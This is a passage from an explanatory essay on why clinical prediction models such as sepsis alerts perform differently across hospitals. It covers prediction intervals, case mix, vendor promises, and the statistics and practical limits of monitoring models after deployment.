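| Tufts Medicine, untuned version 2 | By patient, Sepsis-3 | 0.86 |
| | By prediction, Sepsis-3 | 0.62 |
| | By prediction, with alerts muted for eight hours after each one | 0.53 |

At Tufts there were six false alerts for each true one by the first method and 24 by the second. The second count is closer to what a nurse would see. Scoring by prediction does not always give such a poor result, since it gave an AUROC of 0.84 at Mass General Brigham. The model at Tufts was untuned, and the researchers there calculated a separate AUROC for each hour of the stay, so the fact that most sepsis begins soon after arrival could not raise the model's score.

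If a hospital measures 0.62 where the developer advertised 0.86, the gap may come only from a difference in method, so the hospital should repeat the developer's method on its own patients before it complains. But if the developer chose a method that makes the model look better than it is, the hospital can complain instead, and perhaps with better reason, that the advertised number does not describe what its staff will experience.

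### How far the patients excuse the developer

Attributing a drop in accuracy to case mix can mean two things. The benchmark that Gulati and colleagues use assumes that the model's risks are right, so a fall to the benchmark is not evidence against the model. The split by error rates instead takes the model's error on each type of patient in the test as given, including any error that a better model would have avoided. If the alert misreads white-cell counts after chemotherapy, the model is at fault, but the split will attribute the resulting drop to the patients when a hospital has more cancer patients than the test did.

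The company's argument about the cancer centre relies on the second meaning. Its test results by group imply a sensitivity of about 53% at the centre, so case mix accounts for 27 points of the 30-point drop from 80% to 50%. The other 3 points could easily be chance in a hospital with 100 septic patients a year. The company is right that the alert did not get worse when it moved to the centre. But to prove this, it would have to produce the results by group, which it had never shown its customers and could have used to predict the drop before the sale.

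The test included only 30 cancer patients, so the true sensitivity for them could plausibly have been from 31% to 69%. That gives 36% to 70% for the centre as a whole, and even 70% is well below the advertised 80%.

A hospital can also calculate the benchmark for the AUROC from a silent run, without waiting to see who falls ill, because it depends only on how the model's predicted risks are spread among the new patients. The benchmark would show how much of the advertised AUROC the hospital should expect to lose even if the model is sound, but it would not reveal a changed relation between the predictors and the outcome.

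Harm to patients matters just as much when case mix is the cause. In 132 of their tests, Gulati and colleagues checked whether decisions based on the model would be worse than treating everyone or treating no one. They tried cutoffs from half to twice the average risk, and 91% of the models did harm, by this measure, at one or more of them. They acknowledge that this criterion is severe, since a hospital uses only one cutoff. At a cutoff equal to the average risk, only 8% did harm, and none did after the researchers corrected the model's average prediction to match the new patients. Correcting the spread of the predictions as well reduced the share of models that did harm anywhere in the full range from 91% to 53%. These corrections take little effort for anyone with local data, and a developer that knows its customers' patients will differ has good reason to offer them.

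The excuse is stronger when the developer could not have done the calculation, either because it had no data on patients of the relevant type or because the difference lies in something that no hospital records. In the first case, the developer still knows that its test left those patients out and can disclose this. A changed relation is usually harder to foresee. But Badgeley and colleagues needed no data from other hospitals to show that their model depended on scanners and hospital routines, and the developer of a commercial model could run the same check before selling it.

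## What a developer can foresee and promise about an untested site

The sepsis company had results for cancer patients, so it could have foreseen trouble at a cancer centre. Most developers know only how a model performed at the hospitals that tested it, while a new customer wants to know how it will perform at its own site. It is fairer to blame a developer for a bad result it could have predicted, and the law also holds makers responsible mainly for risks they could reasonably have foreseen.

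### Why the average says little about the next hospital

The nine networked hospitals that ran version 1 of Epic's sepsis model had AUROCs of 0.54, 0.56, 0.60, 0.66, 0.69, 0.69, 0.70, 0.72 and 0.72. The mean is 0.65, and the standard deviation, the typical distance from the mean, is 0.07. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is 0.60 to 0.71. Four of the nine hospitals fall outside that interval, so a manager at a tenth hospital would be wrong to read it as the range to expect there.

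A confidence interval describes the uncertainty about the average, and it shrinks as more hospitals join the study. With 900 hospitals and the same spread, it would run from about 0.65 to 0.66, although individual hospitals would differ as much as before. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) compares eight real trials of a treatment, whose results agree closely, with 80 invented studies whose results vary widely. Both sets give exactly the same average and confidence interval, but a doctor should draw very different conclusions from them.

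A prediction interval includes the differences between sites. Snell, Hua and colleagues (2016), in *Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data helped externally validate the performance*, give the formula:

prediction interval = mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of true performance across sites, SE is the standard error of the mean, and N is the number of sites. The multiplier t comes from the t-distribution with N − 2 degrees of freedom. It is larger when there are few sites, because τ is then more uncertain.

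For the nine hospitals, τ is about 0.069, since chance added little to the spread. SE is 0.069 ÷ √9, or 0.023, and t is 2.36. The interval is 0.65 ± 0.17, or 0.48 to 0.83, so the model might be useless or quite good at a tenth hospital. (The textbook version for a simple sample uses N − 1 degrees of freedom and gives 0.49 to 0.82.)

*Summarising and validating test accuracy results across multiple studies* recommends also stating how likely a test is to perform acceptably in a new population. By the same calculation, a tenth hospital has about a 9% chance of reaching 0.76, the bottom of Epic's advertised range, and about a 24% chance of falling below 0.60. A developer with these nine results could foresee that about one in four similar hospitals would get less than 0.60, but not which ones.

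Epic had results from three sites, not nine, when it released version 1. With three sites, t is 12.7, which makes almost any interval too wide to use. Four sites are also too few. The tuned copies of version 2 had AUROCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92, and the formula gives a range from 0.65 to above 1, which is impossible for an AUROC. Calculating on a logit scale, which keeps the results between 0 and 1, gives 0.48 to 0.98. Version 2 may well be much more consistent than that, but results from four health systems are too few to establish that. The FDA's draft guidance suggests three sites, which may be enough to show that a device can work but not to support a useful promise about a fourth site.

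### When the next hospital is not like the others

The calculation assumes that the tenth hospital resembles the other nine. Higgins and colleagues call this exchangeability, meaning that before seeing the results, nobody has a reason to expect better results at one site than at another. The assumption may be less plausible for a hospital in another network, with different staff and record-keeping. It fails for a cancer centre, because the model did worse at the hospitals with more cancer patients.

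The formula also assumes that performance is normally distributed across sites, and *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* warns that predictions depend on this assumption. Six of the nine hospitals were between 0.66 and 0.72 and none was higher, so the upper end of 0.83 is probably too high.

If a known trait affects performance, the developer can take it into account. A straight line fitted to the nine AUROCs and sepsis rates predicts an AUROC of 0.71 (interval 0.59 to 0.83) for a hospital where 4.5% of patients have sepsis, and 0.57 (0.44 to 0.69) for one where 12% do. The second hospital has more reason to worry, but the slope depends heavily on two hospitals with high sepsis rates, so the line is better grounds for a warning than for a precise figure.

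### A forecast that held up in new countries

The COVID-19 mortality model tested on 24 groups of patients shows how well a prediction interval can perform. The model uses only age, high blood pressure and heart disease. *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* (de Jong, Rousset and colleagues, 2022) reported its AUROC and its ratio of actual to predicted deaths, which is 1 when the model predicts the right total. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* (Damen, Arshi and colleagues, 2024) later tested the same model in nine low- and middle-income countries, including Nigeria, Zimbabwe and India, on patients with a median age of 43.

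| Test of the COVID-19 model | Average | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, first 24 groups | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.80 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| AUROC, nine further countries | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.81 | 0.62 to 0.87 |
| Actual ÷ predicted deaths, first 24 groups | 0.65 | 0.52 to 0.82 | 0.23 to 1.89 |
| Actual ÷ predicted deaths, nine further countries | 1.32 | 0.82 to 2.12 | 0.35 to 4.99 |

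The model ranked patients about as well in the new countries as in the old ones. Its predicted risks were too high on average in the old countries and somewhat too low in the new ones. The new average of 1.32 is far outside the first confidence interval but inside the first prediction interval. Promising the first average would have misled hospitals in the new countries. A developer that promised the prediction interval instead would have told them to expect errors in either direction and to correct the model on their own patients first.

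Damen and colleagues also had to drop 94 of the 109 models they might have tested, because the data from these countries lacked necessary inputs, such as scans or blood tests, for all or most patients. A promise about a model's AUROC does not help a hospital that cannot supply the model's inputs.

### Leaving out one site at a time

Before selling a model, a developer with data from several sites can simulate deploying it at a new one. The developer trains the model on all the sites but one, tests it on the site left out, and repeats this until each site has been left out once. Statisticians call this internal–external cross-validation. The developer then enters the results into the prediction-interval formula.

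Snell and colleagues estimated how well a simple model would perform in a new population, using 12 studies of 10,002 patients whose doctors suspected a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. The model used sex, recent surgery or bed rest, and swelling of the calf. Its weights hardly changed whichever study they left out, and the AUROC averaged 0.69. They called performance good if the AUROC was at least 0.7 and the spread of the predicted risks was about right. The chance of good performance in a new population was only 3%, even after correcting the model's baseline risk there.

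A model of breast cancer deaths did better. It had a 67% chance of performing well with this correction and a 22% chance without it. A developer with these figures can promise a hospital that the model will probably work if the hospital corrects the baseline risk first, and probably will not otherwise. The developer would also have little excuse for selling the model without telling the hospital to make the correction.

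#### Schizophrenia models that failed in other trials

Testing a model on patients from the same source as its training data can be a poor substitute for testing it at a new site. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) used data from five international trials of antipsychotic drugs, with 1,513 patients, to predict whose schizophrenia symptoms would be in remission after four weeks. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

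| How the researchers tested the models | Mean balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| On the patients used for training | 0.72 |
| On other patients from the same trial | 0.60 |
| On patients from each of the other trials | 0.54 |
| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 |

When models trained on one trial were tested on another, only three of the 20 pairings gave results clearly above chance. Chekroud and colleagues suggest that the patients differed too much between trials, that the trials had not collected the most useful data, or that outcomes depend heavily on context. A trial's rules about whom to enrol and how to treat them are the same for all its patients, so a model trained on that trial alone cannot learn their effects. A model trained at one hospital likewise cannot learn the effects of rules that the hospital applies to all its patients.

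Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, think the failure had less to do with differences between trials than with the models, which used up to 217 inputs for fewer than 1,500 training patients. They pooled 18 trials and split the patients at random, so that differences between trials could not explain a failure. One type of model had a balanced accuracy of 0.61 with 33 inputs, which fell to 0.53 when they added 104 columns of random numbers. They then combined several models, each with the 33 inputs, and tested the combination on each trial after training it on the others. For 16 of the 18 trials, accuracy was within the range expected from random splits.

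This is good evidence that a better-built model would have carried over, though not very accurately. It doesn't entirely explain the fall from 0.60 to 0.54, since the models tested within one trial had just as many inputs and fewer training patients. But the 0.60 was probably a little too high, because Chekroud and colleagues chose the best of 400 settings using the same patients. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* also reports models that carried over, with a balanced accuracy of about 0.65 when researchers trained on one group of patients with psychosis and tested on another.

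The dispute affects blame, because the builders could have fixed models that had too many inputs, but nobody was at fault if the trials were too different. Either way, training the models on all but one trial and testing them on the one left out, for each trial in turn, exposed the weakness before any clinic used them. A commercial developer that has data from several sites and skips this test can hardly call a later failure unforeseeable.

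### Stress tests on imagined hospitals

Developers can also run a stress test, in which they reweight their test results to resemble a whole range of possible hospitals, not only one known customer. With the sepsis alert's 81% sensitivity for patients without cancer and 50% for those with it, the estimates are:

| Share of a hospital's septic patients who have cancer | Expected sensitivity |
|---|---|
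| 3%, as in the company's test | 80% |
| 30% | 72% |
| 50% | 65% |
| 68% | 60%, the same as staff alone |
| 90% | 53% |

The company could therefore have estimated what share of septic patients would need to have cancer before the alert stopped outperforming the staff it assists. The estimate would have been imprecise because the test included so few cancer patients. If the alert's true sensitivity for them were 31%, it would do worse than staff once 42% of septic patients had cancer, but at 69% it would never do worse.

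Rebuilding the test set can also reveal shortcuts, as it did for Badgeley and colleagues' hip-fracture model. But no stress test can imitate a difference that nobody recorded. In Futoma and colleagues' example, hospital A treated every patient under its antibiotics programme, so no reweighting of its records could have produced a patient from hospital B. Data from several hospitals help only if somebody has recorded how the hospitals differ. Van Calster and colleagues suggest using traits of the site, such as the type of centre, as inputs to the model, and measuring how much clinicians differ in recording the same thing.

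### Models built in well-resourced hospitals

In *Medical AI and Contextual Bias* (2019), the legal scholar Nicholson Price argues that some local failures are predictable from where developers get their data. Most American medical AI, he writes, comes from leading academic hospitals. These hospitals have the best data and reputations, and using their records may also make it easier to satisfy regulators and insurers. Price expects the resulting tools to do worse in community hospitals and rural clinics.

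Patients may differ from one hospital to another. In New York City in 2009, white patients were about three times as likely as Black patients to be admitted to an academic medical centre, though Boston had no such gap. Hospitals' resources also differ, which changes which treatment is best. Suppose a surgeon removing what looked like an inflamed gallbladder discovers cancer. A specialist team may do best to remove the cancer at once, but a surgeon without the training or instruments may do better to stop and refer the patient, because a torn gallbladder can spread the cancer through the abdomen. A model trained only on the specialist team's operations could give that surgeon dangerous advice.

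Price admitted in 2019 to having no actual example of such a failure. Later evidence partly supports the argument. For example, inputs for COVID-19 models were missing in poorer countries, and eye photographs were rejected in Thai clinics. But accuracy has not always been worse at hospitals with fewer resources. Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model had its best AUROC at a safety-net hospital in Cleveland and its worst at the University of Michigan, and Duke's sepsis model did very well in community emergency departments in Ohio.

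Developers should therefore expect performance to change at a different kind of hospital, but not assume that it will get worse. Price's argument is stronger for systems that recommend treatments than for those that estimate risks. The developer of a system that recommends treatments knows what staff and equipment its training hospitals had, and can tell buyers which of these the recommendations depend on.

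### What an honest promise would contain

Even a good range will be wrong for some hospitals. If Epic's 731 hospitals with version 2 each had a correct 95% prediction interval, about 37 would have results outside it, half of them below it. A promise therefore needs to include what happens when a hospital's results fall outside the range.

Suppose the sepsis company had tested its alert at 12 general hospitals and found a mean sensitivity of 80%, with a standard deviation of 5 points between hospitals. It could honestly have promised the following:

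- At a similar general hospital, the alert should catch between 68% and 92% of septic patients.
- This holds for adults whose blood counts are available on time, at hospitals where few septic patients have cancer. The company's test included only 30 septic patients with cancer, and the alert missed half of them.
- The hospital should first run the alert silently until it has recorded at least 100 septic patients. The company will help with this and supply the software to do it.
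- The hospital should switch the alert off if care with it is worse than care without it, and the company will then refund the fee.

The range should come with a list of the hospitals used to calculate it. Otherwise a company could narrow the range by leaving unusual hospitals out of the test.

Each hospital also needs its own cutoff, which Patel and colleagues advise setting by net benefit. At a cutoff of 45, Epic's End-of-Life Care Index had a sensitivity of 63% among patients with metastatic cancer but only 23% among people aged 65 or older in general.

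#### Net benefit and when to stop

Net benefit combines the patients a system catches with the false alarms it causes:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × p ÷ (1 − p)

Here n is the number of patients, and p is the lowest risk at which staff think acting is worthwhile. If they would examine up to ten patients to find one with sepsis, p is 10% and p ÷ (1 − p) is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel out one correctly detected case.

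Suppose each of the ten hospitals admits 2,000 adults a year, and its staff, without the alert, catch 60 septic patients and raise 180 false alarms. Their net benefit is 60/2,000 − (180/2,000 × 1/9) = 0.02, or 20 per 1,000 patients. The table compares this with three ways of using the alert. Its false-alarm numbers are invented.

| Way of working | Septic patients caught | False alarms | Net benefit per 1,000 patients |
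|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone, at any of the hospitals | 60 | 180 | 20 |
| One of the nine hospitals, with the alert | 80 | 270 | 25 |
| Cancer centre, relying on the alert | 50 | 270 | 10 |
| Cancer centre, own checks plus the alert | 75 | 360 | 17.5 |

The nine hospitals should keep the alert. The cancer centre should not rely on it, whatever value of p it chooses, because the alert catches fewer patients than staff do and raises more false alarms. Whether the centre should add the alert to its own checks depends on how many false alarms staff think one catch is worth. If they think it is worth 9, the 15 extra catches justify up to 135 extra false alarms, fewer than the 180 the alert would add. If they thought it was worth 19, the combination would be better than staff alone.

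The hospital should therefore choose p before it sees the results, so that it can't pick the value that gives the answer it wants. It should also agree with the company on how many cases to collect, since a bad month could be due to chance. Net benefit counts the patients caught but doesn't measure whether they recover. *Summarising and validating test accuracy results across multiple studies* describes a randomised trial as the best way to find out whether a test improves outcomes.

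### If vendors stay away from unusual hospitals

Such promises could lead vendors to sell only to hospitals that resemble their test sites. *AI Bias Liability* (2026) already describes concern about uneven performance, and the legal risk it creates for clinicians and hospitals, as a central barrier to adopting medical AI. Price similarly objects to labels that restrict a tool to hospitals like those where it was trained. If hospitals follow these labels, places without specialists lose the expertise that medical AI was supposed to bring them.

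Amirfar (2025), an administrator at a safety-net hospital in Brooklyn, writes in *Will AI Widen or Close the Disparity Gap* that such low-resource hospitals were often among the last to benefit from electronic records, diagnostic technologies and telemedicine. They may also face insurers that use AI to deny claims, while they cannot afford comparable systems themselves.

Refusing to sell to unusual hospitals can prevent more benefit than harm. Suppose a vendor turns away ten of them. Each year, the alert would have caught 20 more septic patients at each of six hospitals and 10 fewer at each of the other four, so refusing all ten means 80 fewer patients are caught. If each hospital had instead run a trial and kept the alert only if it helped, together they would have caught 120 more patients a year.

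A vendor that does not know how its product will perform at an unusual hospital can still offer the hospital a trial without promising any result. Somebody has to pay for the trial, and small hospitals may not have the staff to run one. Price recommends public spending on data from poorer hospitals and a rule requiring developers to show some evidence from different kinds of site. In *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, Price and Cohen (2024) propose making hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries within them, provided the hospitals have access to the information they need. That would give hospitals a strong reason to demand ranges and trials from vendors, but a poor hospital that cannot afford a trial might decide not to buy the product.

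## Whether a local failure can be detected, and by whom

An offer to refund hospitals where the alert performs badly is worth little if nobody can detect the poor performance. A duty to monitor has the same weakness, because it is hard to blame a company or a hospital for missing a failure that it could not have detected from its data. A hospital has few septic patients, so for a while it cannot distinguish a bad model from bad luck.

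### How many patients it takes to see a fall

Suppose one of the nine general hospitals wants to know whether its alert still catches 80% of septic patients or now catches only 70%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and it wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. The usual formula for the number of septic patients it needs is:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁)]²

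Here p₀ is the expected sensitivity and p₁ is the lower one. The 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. With p₀ = 0.8 and p₁ = 0.7, the formula gives 109 patients. A hospital that treats 100 septic patients a year would need about 13 months to see that many. By then the weakened alert will have missed about 11 patients it would once have caught.

Large falls show up much sooner. Detecting a fall from 80% to 50% takes about 13 patients by the formula, or 17 by an exact calculation, which is more reliable for such small numbers. The cancer centre could therefore learn within about two months that the alert was not catching the advertised 80%.

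The centre could show that the company's figure was wrong for its patients long before it could show that the alert was harming them, because the harm would be a smaller difference to detect. Detecting a fall from the 60% that staff caught without the alert to 50% with it would take 151 patients, or 18 months, even if the centre knew the 60% exactly.

All of these figures depend on someone counting the septic patients the alert missed. If staff look for sepsis mainly in people the alert has flagged, some missed cases go uncounted, and the alert's sensitivity looks higher than it is.

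### What pooling gains and hides

A company with results from all ten hospitals would have data on 1,000 septic patients a year. The table shows the formula applied to different groupings of these patients.

| Whose septic patients | Number a year | Fall in sensitivity | Patients needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general hospital | 100 | 80% to 70% | 109 | 13 months |
| A group making up a tenth of them | 10 | 80% to 70% | 109 | 11 years |
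| All ten hospitals | 1,000 | 80% to 70% | 109 | 6 weeks |
| Cancer centre | 100 | 80% to 50% | 13 | 7 weeks |
| All ten hospitals, if only the cancer centre is at 50% | 1,000 | 80% to 77% | 1,139 | 14 months |
| Cancer patients at one general hospital | 3 | 80% to 50% | 13 | 4 years |
| Cancer patients at all nine general hospitals | 27 | 80% to 50% | 13 | 6 months |

Pooling data across hospitals helps a great deal when the alert has become worse everywhere. If the problem is at one hospital, pooling delays its discovery from 7 weeks to 14 months, and the total does not show which hospital to look at. For cancer patients at the general hospitals, pooling cuts the time to detect a problem from four years to six months, but only if somebody counts those patients separately.

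Even millions of records may not reveal a local failure unless someone analyses the affected group separately. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) propose MedLog, a standard format for recording each use of a medical AI model, including its inputs, its output and, where possible, what happened to the patient. They tried it on an Epic model for missed appointments at Mount Sinai in New York, which made 2.9 million predictions in eight months. For evening appointments, the model predicted that 32% of patients would not come, but 59% missed their appointments. Because only 2,122 of the predictions were for evening appointments, this error moved the overall average by only about 0.02 percentage points.

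### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A hospital usually knows within days whether a patient had sepsis, but other outcomes take much longer to confirm. In breast screening, a mammogram ideally counts as normal only after the woman's next screening. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, which covers Google's mammography system in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), used 39 months of follow-up. By the time such results come in, the clinic may have replaced the software, the X-ray machine or both.

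One way to shorten the wait is to track an earlier event. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* gives the example of a model that predicts whether patients will survive for 30 days. The hospital could check how well the model predicts survival to day 5 and treat a drop in performance as an early warning. This works only if predictions of the two outcomes get worse together. A model might still identify the patients who die quickly but have become useless for those who decline slowly.

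Some outcomes never reach the hospital that made the prediction. Noori and colleagues point out that the relevant records may sit in another health system, a registry or an insurer's claims database. If a patient goes home without an alert and enters a different hospital with sepsis two days later, the first hospital may count the lack of an alert as correct.

### When a useful alert spoils its own score

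Successful treatment can make an accurate model look inaccurate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. When doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and the patient's blood pressure holds, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records.

In an invented example, 100 of a hospital's 2,000 patients would go into shock if nobody acted on the model's flags. The model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100, and treatment prevents shock in 40 of the 80.

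| | If nobody acts on the model | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who go into shock | 80 | 40 |
| Other patients who go into shock | 20 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |

The model appears to perform worse when the treatment works better. If doctors prevented all 80 cases, its measured sensitivity would be zero. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When the model raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and positive predictive value by about 65%. A hospital that trusted these figures might retrain or abandon a model that was saving lives.

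The same distortion can affect the sepsis alert. Because Sepsis-3 requires failing organs, a patient whose organs keep working because of an early alert may not be counted as septic.

Ansari and colleagues discuss three existing remedies. A hospital can hide the model's output for a random sample of patients and measure accuracy on them, but this becomes hard to justify once staff depend on the model. It can track patients' health instead of the model's accuracy, but then a poor result may only mean that doctors ignore the alerts or have no good treatment. It can also add the treatment to the model as an input, but then the model must include everything that affects both who gets treated and how they fare, which few prediction models do.

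Their own proposal is to estimate how many events the alert prevented and add them back:

sensitivity = 1 − (events among unflagged patients) ÷ (observed events + prevented events)

The hospital estimates the prevented events by comparing treatment before and after it installed the model. If doctors now treat 160 more patients a year, and the treatment lowers the risk of shock by 25 percentage points, they prevent 40 cases a year. Sensitivity is then 1 − 20 ÷ (60 + 40), or 80%, which is the correct figure.

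The correction recovered the true figures in simulations, but it requires an estimate of how well the treatment works in these patients. Unrecorded differences between treated and untreated people can bias that estimate. The correction also assumes that doctors respond only to alerts and that each patient gets a single prediction, so it does not yet cover Epic's sepsis model.

The distortion can also run the other way, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) warn in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. If doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome, more of those patients may die. The model will then look accurate because of the harm it has caused, and a hospital that monitors only accuracy would not detect that harm.

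### Two changes that no developer made

A model's input data can change even when its developer has changed nothing and the patients are the same. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, uses a model with 48 inputs to predict which chronically ill patients will need a hospital stay in the coming year, so that nurses can follow them up. Noori and colleagues describe how, in mid-2023, Clalit's monitoring system detected that values of one input, the blood enzyme lactate dehydrogenase, had drifted away from those in the training data. Investigators traced the drift to March 2023, when Clalit switched to a new laboratory test kit.

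The monitoring detected the change, but the change had little effect on predicted risk. Clalit reran the model with and without a correction for the new kit. After 18 months, the drift would have moved the predicted risk by more than 0.1% for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than 1% for about 1% of them. Drift in a more important input could have done more damage.

*A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in breast screening where an upgrade to the software that processes mammograms made an AI system recall far more women for further tests. The upgrade changed the sharpness of the images, but people could barely see the difference.

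Researchers ran the AI on images from women who had already been screened in the Grampian region of Scotland between 2016 and 2019, so it did not affect their care. With the same AI and threshold throughout, it would have recalled 8% to 13% of women each month on the old software and 24% to 39% on the new. The radiologists who did the first reading recalled about 4% to 7% before the upgrade and 3% to 8% after it. The vendor made the AI's recall rate steadier by setting a separate threshold for each software version, which required local images with known outcomes.

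Such differences are common. Mackenzie and colleagues collected the settings of 498 British mammography systems in 2023 and early 2024. They found seven machine models, each with two to seven versions of the workstation software and at least three image-processing settings. Manufacturers also store this information in different parts of the image file, so an AI company would have to know where each manufacturer puts it.

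Good results on a large set of old images do not rule out problems with new cases. Google's system did well on 115,973 mammograms from five NHS screening services, but when researchers ran it on new cases at 12 sites, without letting it influence care, they found a distribution shift and had to adjust the threshold. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) compared a commercial system's performance on three devices in Switzerland. The study's 22,673 mammograms included only 130 cancers, an average of 43 per device, so a threshold fitted to each device would be based on few cancers.

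### Monitoring without outcomes

In the Scottish case, the change could be detected without knowing who had cancer. A screening unit could notice the recall rate jump from 10% to 30% after about 25 women, whom it sees within days. Comparing that rate with the radiologists' indicates that the women themselves had probably not changed.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) distinguishes monitoring a model's inputs from monitoring its outputs, and neither necessarily requires data on patient outcomes. But either can change without a loss of accuracy. Clalit's alarm was correct about the blood test but would have been misleading as evidence about the model. Accuracy can also fall without a change in how many patients are flagged. At the cancer centre, the alert might flag the usual share of patients but the wrong ones.

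#### Asking whether similar models still agree

A newer method tries to raise an alarm only when a shift is harmful. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, call it D3M. It builds on the fact that many slightly different models fit the same training data about equally well. They tend to agree on familiar patients, and when they start to disagree, the training data probably no longer settle the answer. The method has three steps:

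- The developer trains a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible predictions for each patient instead of one.
- The developer draws many batches of patients from data set aside from the same source. For each batch, it samples a number of alternative sets of predictions and records the largest share of patients on whom any of them differs from the main model.
- The hospital makes the same calculation on batches of new patients. If disagreement is higher than in, say, 95% of the developer's batches, the software raises an alarm.

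D3M is designed to raise a false alarm on about 5% of batches when the hospital's patients are like the developer's. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that it will detect harmful shifts, given enough patients, and will not raise an alarm during harmless ones. The proof depends on assumptions about how the data changed and how the true outcomes relate to the inputs, which a hospital cannot check without outcome data.

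No method that uses only inputs and predictions can detect a pure concept shift. If a new treatment changes which patients deteriorate but their records look the same as before, D3M's result won't change. D3M might do better at the cancer centre, where many patients have blood counts that were rare in the company's test. But if all the plausible models make the same errors on those counts, their predictions will match and D3M will miss the failure.

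D3M also has to be part of the model from the start and requires a neural network or something that learns in a similar way. A hospital could not add it to version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, which consists of decision trees.

#### A failure that only outcomes revealed

A model called BEACON, which an intensive care unit in Bern uses to predict circulatory failure, shows why detecting a failure still requires data on outcomes. The model bases its predictions partly on blood lactate. Among patients whose circulation did fail within eight hours, Noori and colleagues found that the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate test was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had apparently learned that doctors order fewer tests when they are not worried, so it gave low risk scores to patients who had not been tested recently.

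BEACON's developers had suspected this and found only a minor effect before release, but they had excluded periods with missing measurements. Clinicians at the bedside would take a falling score as good news. Researchers found the problem only when they compared logged predictions with patients' later outcomes.

### Formal tests and false alarms

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with statistical tests whose error rates are known in advance. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. They propose one test for changes in the data and a separate test for drops in performance beyond a tolerated amount. If performance has dropped that much, the hospital looks for the patients most affected and collects outcomes for them. Under this scheme, Clalit would have investigated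 the new test kit and then left the model alone.

The separation is sensible, but tolerating some drop means the second test needs many more patients. If the hospital in the first example tolerates a drop of 5 percentage points, it has to distinguish a sensitivity of 70% from one of 75%. That takes 483 septic patients, nearly five years' worth, instead of 109. But a hospital that tolerates no drop will eventually raise an alarm over a trivial one.

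Repeated tests also produce false alarms. Ten hospitals that each run a 5% test every week would together have about 26 false alarms a year, even if the alert worked well everywhere. Staff could soon start to ignore them, as nurses do when they get too many sepsis alerts. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that control the rate of false alarms across many tests, but a stricter test needs more patients to detect the same fall in performance.

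The Bern unit had an alarm of this kind. Noori and colleagues tracked the difference in BEACON's AUROC between men and women in successive 18-day periods. In February 2026 the difference reached 0.31 for circulatory failure, and the running total they used as a monitor briefly crossed its warning line before falling again. The researchers think the spike was probably due to small numbers, as the unit had logged only 64 women in 114 days. Over the whole period, the model was still less accurate for women, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.87 for men.

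### Who has the data and the staff

A developer has customers at many sites but often receives no outcome data from them, while a hospital has outcome data but only for a few cases, and often has few people who can analyse it. Surveys show that many American hospitals test their models, though this varies widely by type of hospital.

Researchers at the University of Minnesota analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 survey. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. According to Healthcare Dive, local testing was more common at hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or had built their own models. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* adds that hospitals were more likely to report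 local tests if they used models for inpatient risk than for billing or outpatient follow-up.

Newer federal figures look better. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Healthcare Dive reports that 82% of those hospitals had evaluated accuracy, 74% had checked for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored their models after introducing them. The rise from 61% to 82% may partly reflect a different question, since the earlier figure counts only tests on a hospital's own data. A hospital could also answer "yes" without having had enough cases to notice a failure.

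The federal survey also shows which hospitals use these models at all. The table combines figures from Healthcare Dive and from *Are hospitals actually using AI?* in Becker's Hospital Review. Critical access hospitals are small facilities far from any other hospital.

| Hospitals | Share using predictive AI in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Part of a health system | 86% |
| Independent | 37% |
| Urban | 81% |
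| Rural | 56% |
| Critical access | 50% |
| All others | 80% |

Half of the critical access hospitals therefore rely on such models and would struggle to check them. A hospital with 20 septic patients a year would need more than five years to detect a fall from 80% to 70%. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review published in July 2026, concludes that institutions' capacity to monitor AI is still uneven and that direct evidence on live monitoring is limited.

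#### What a local test costs

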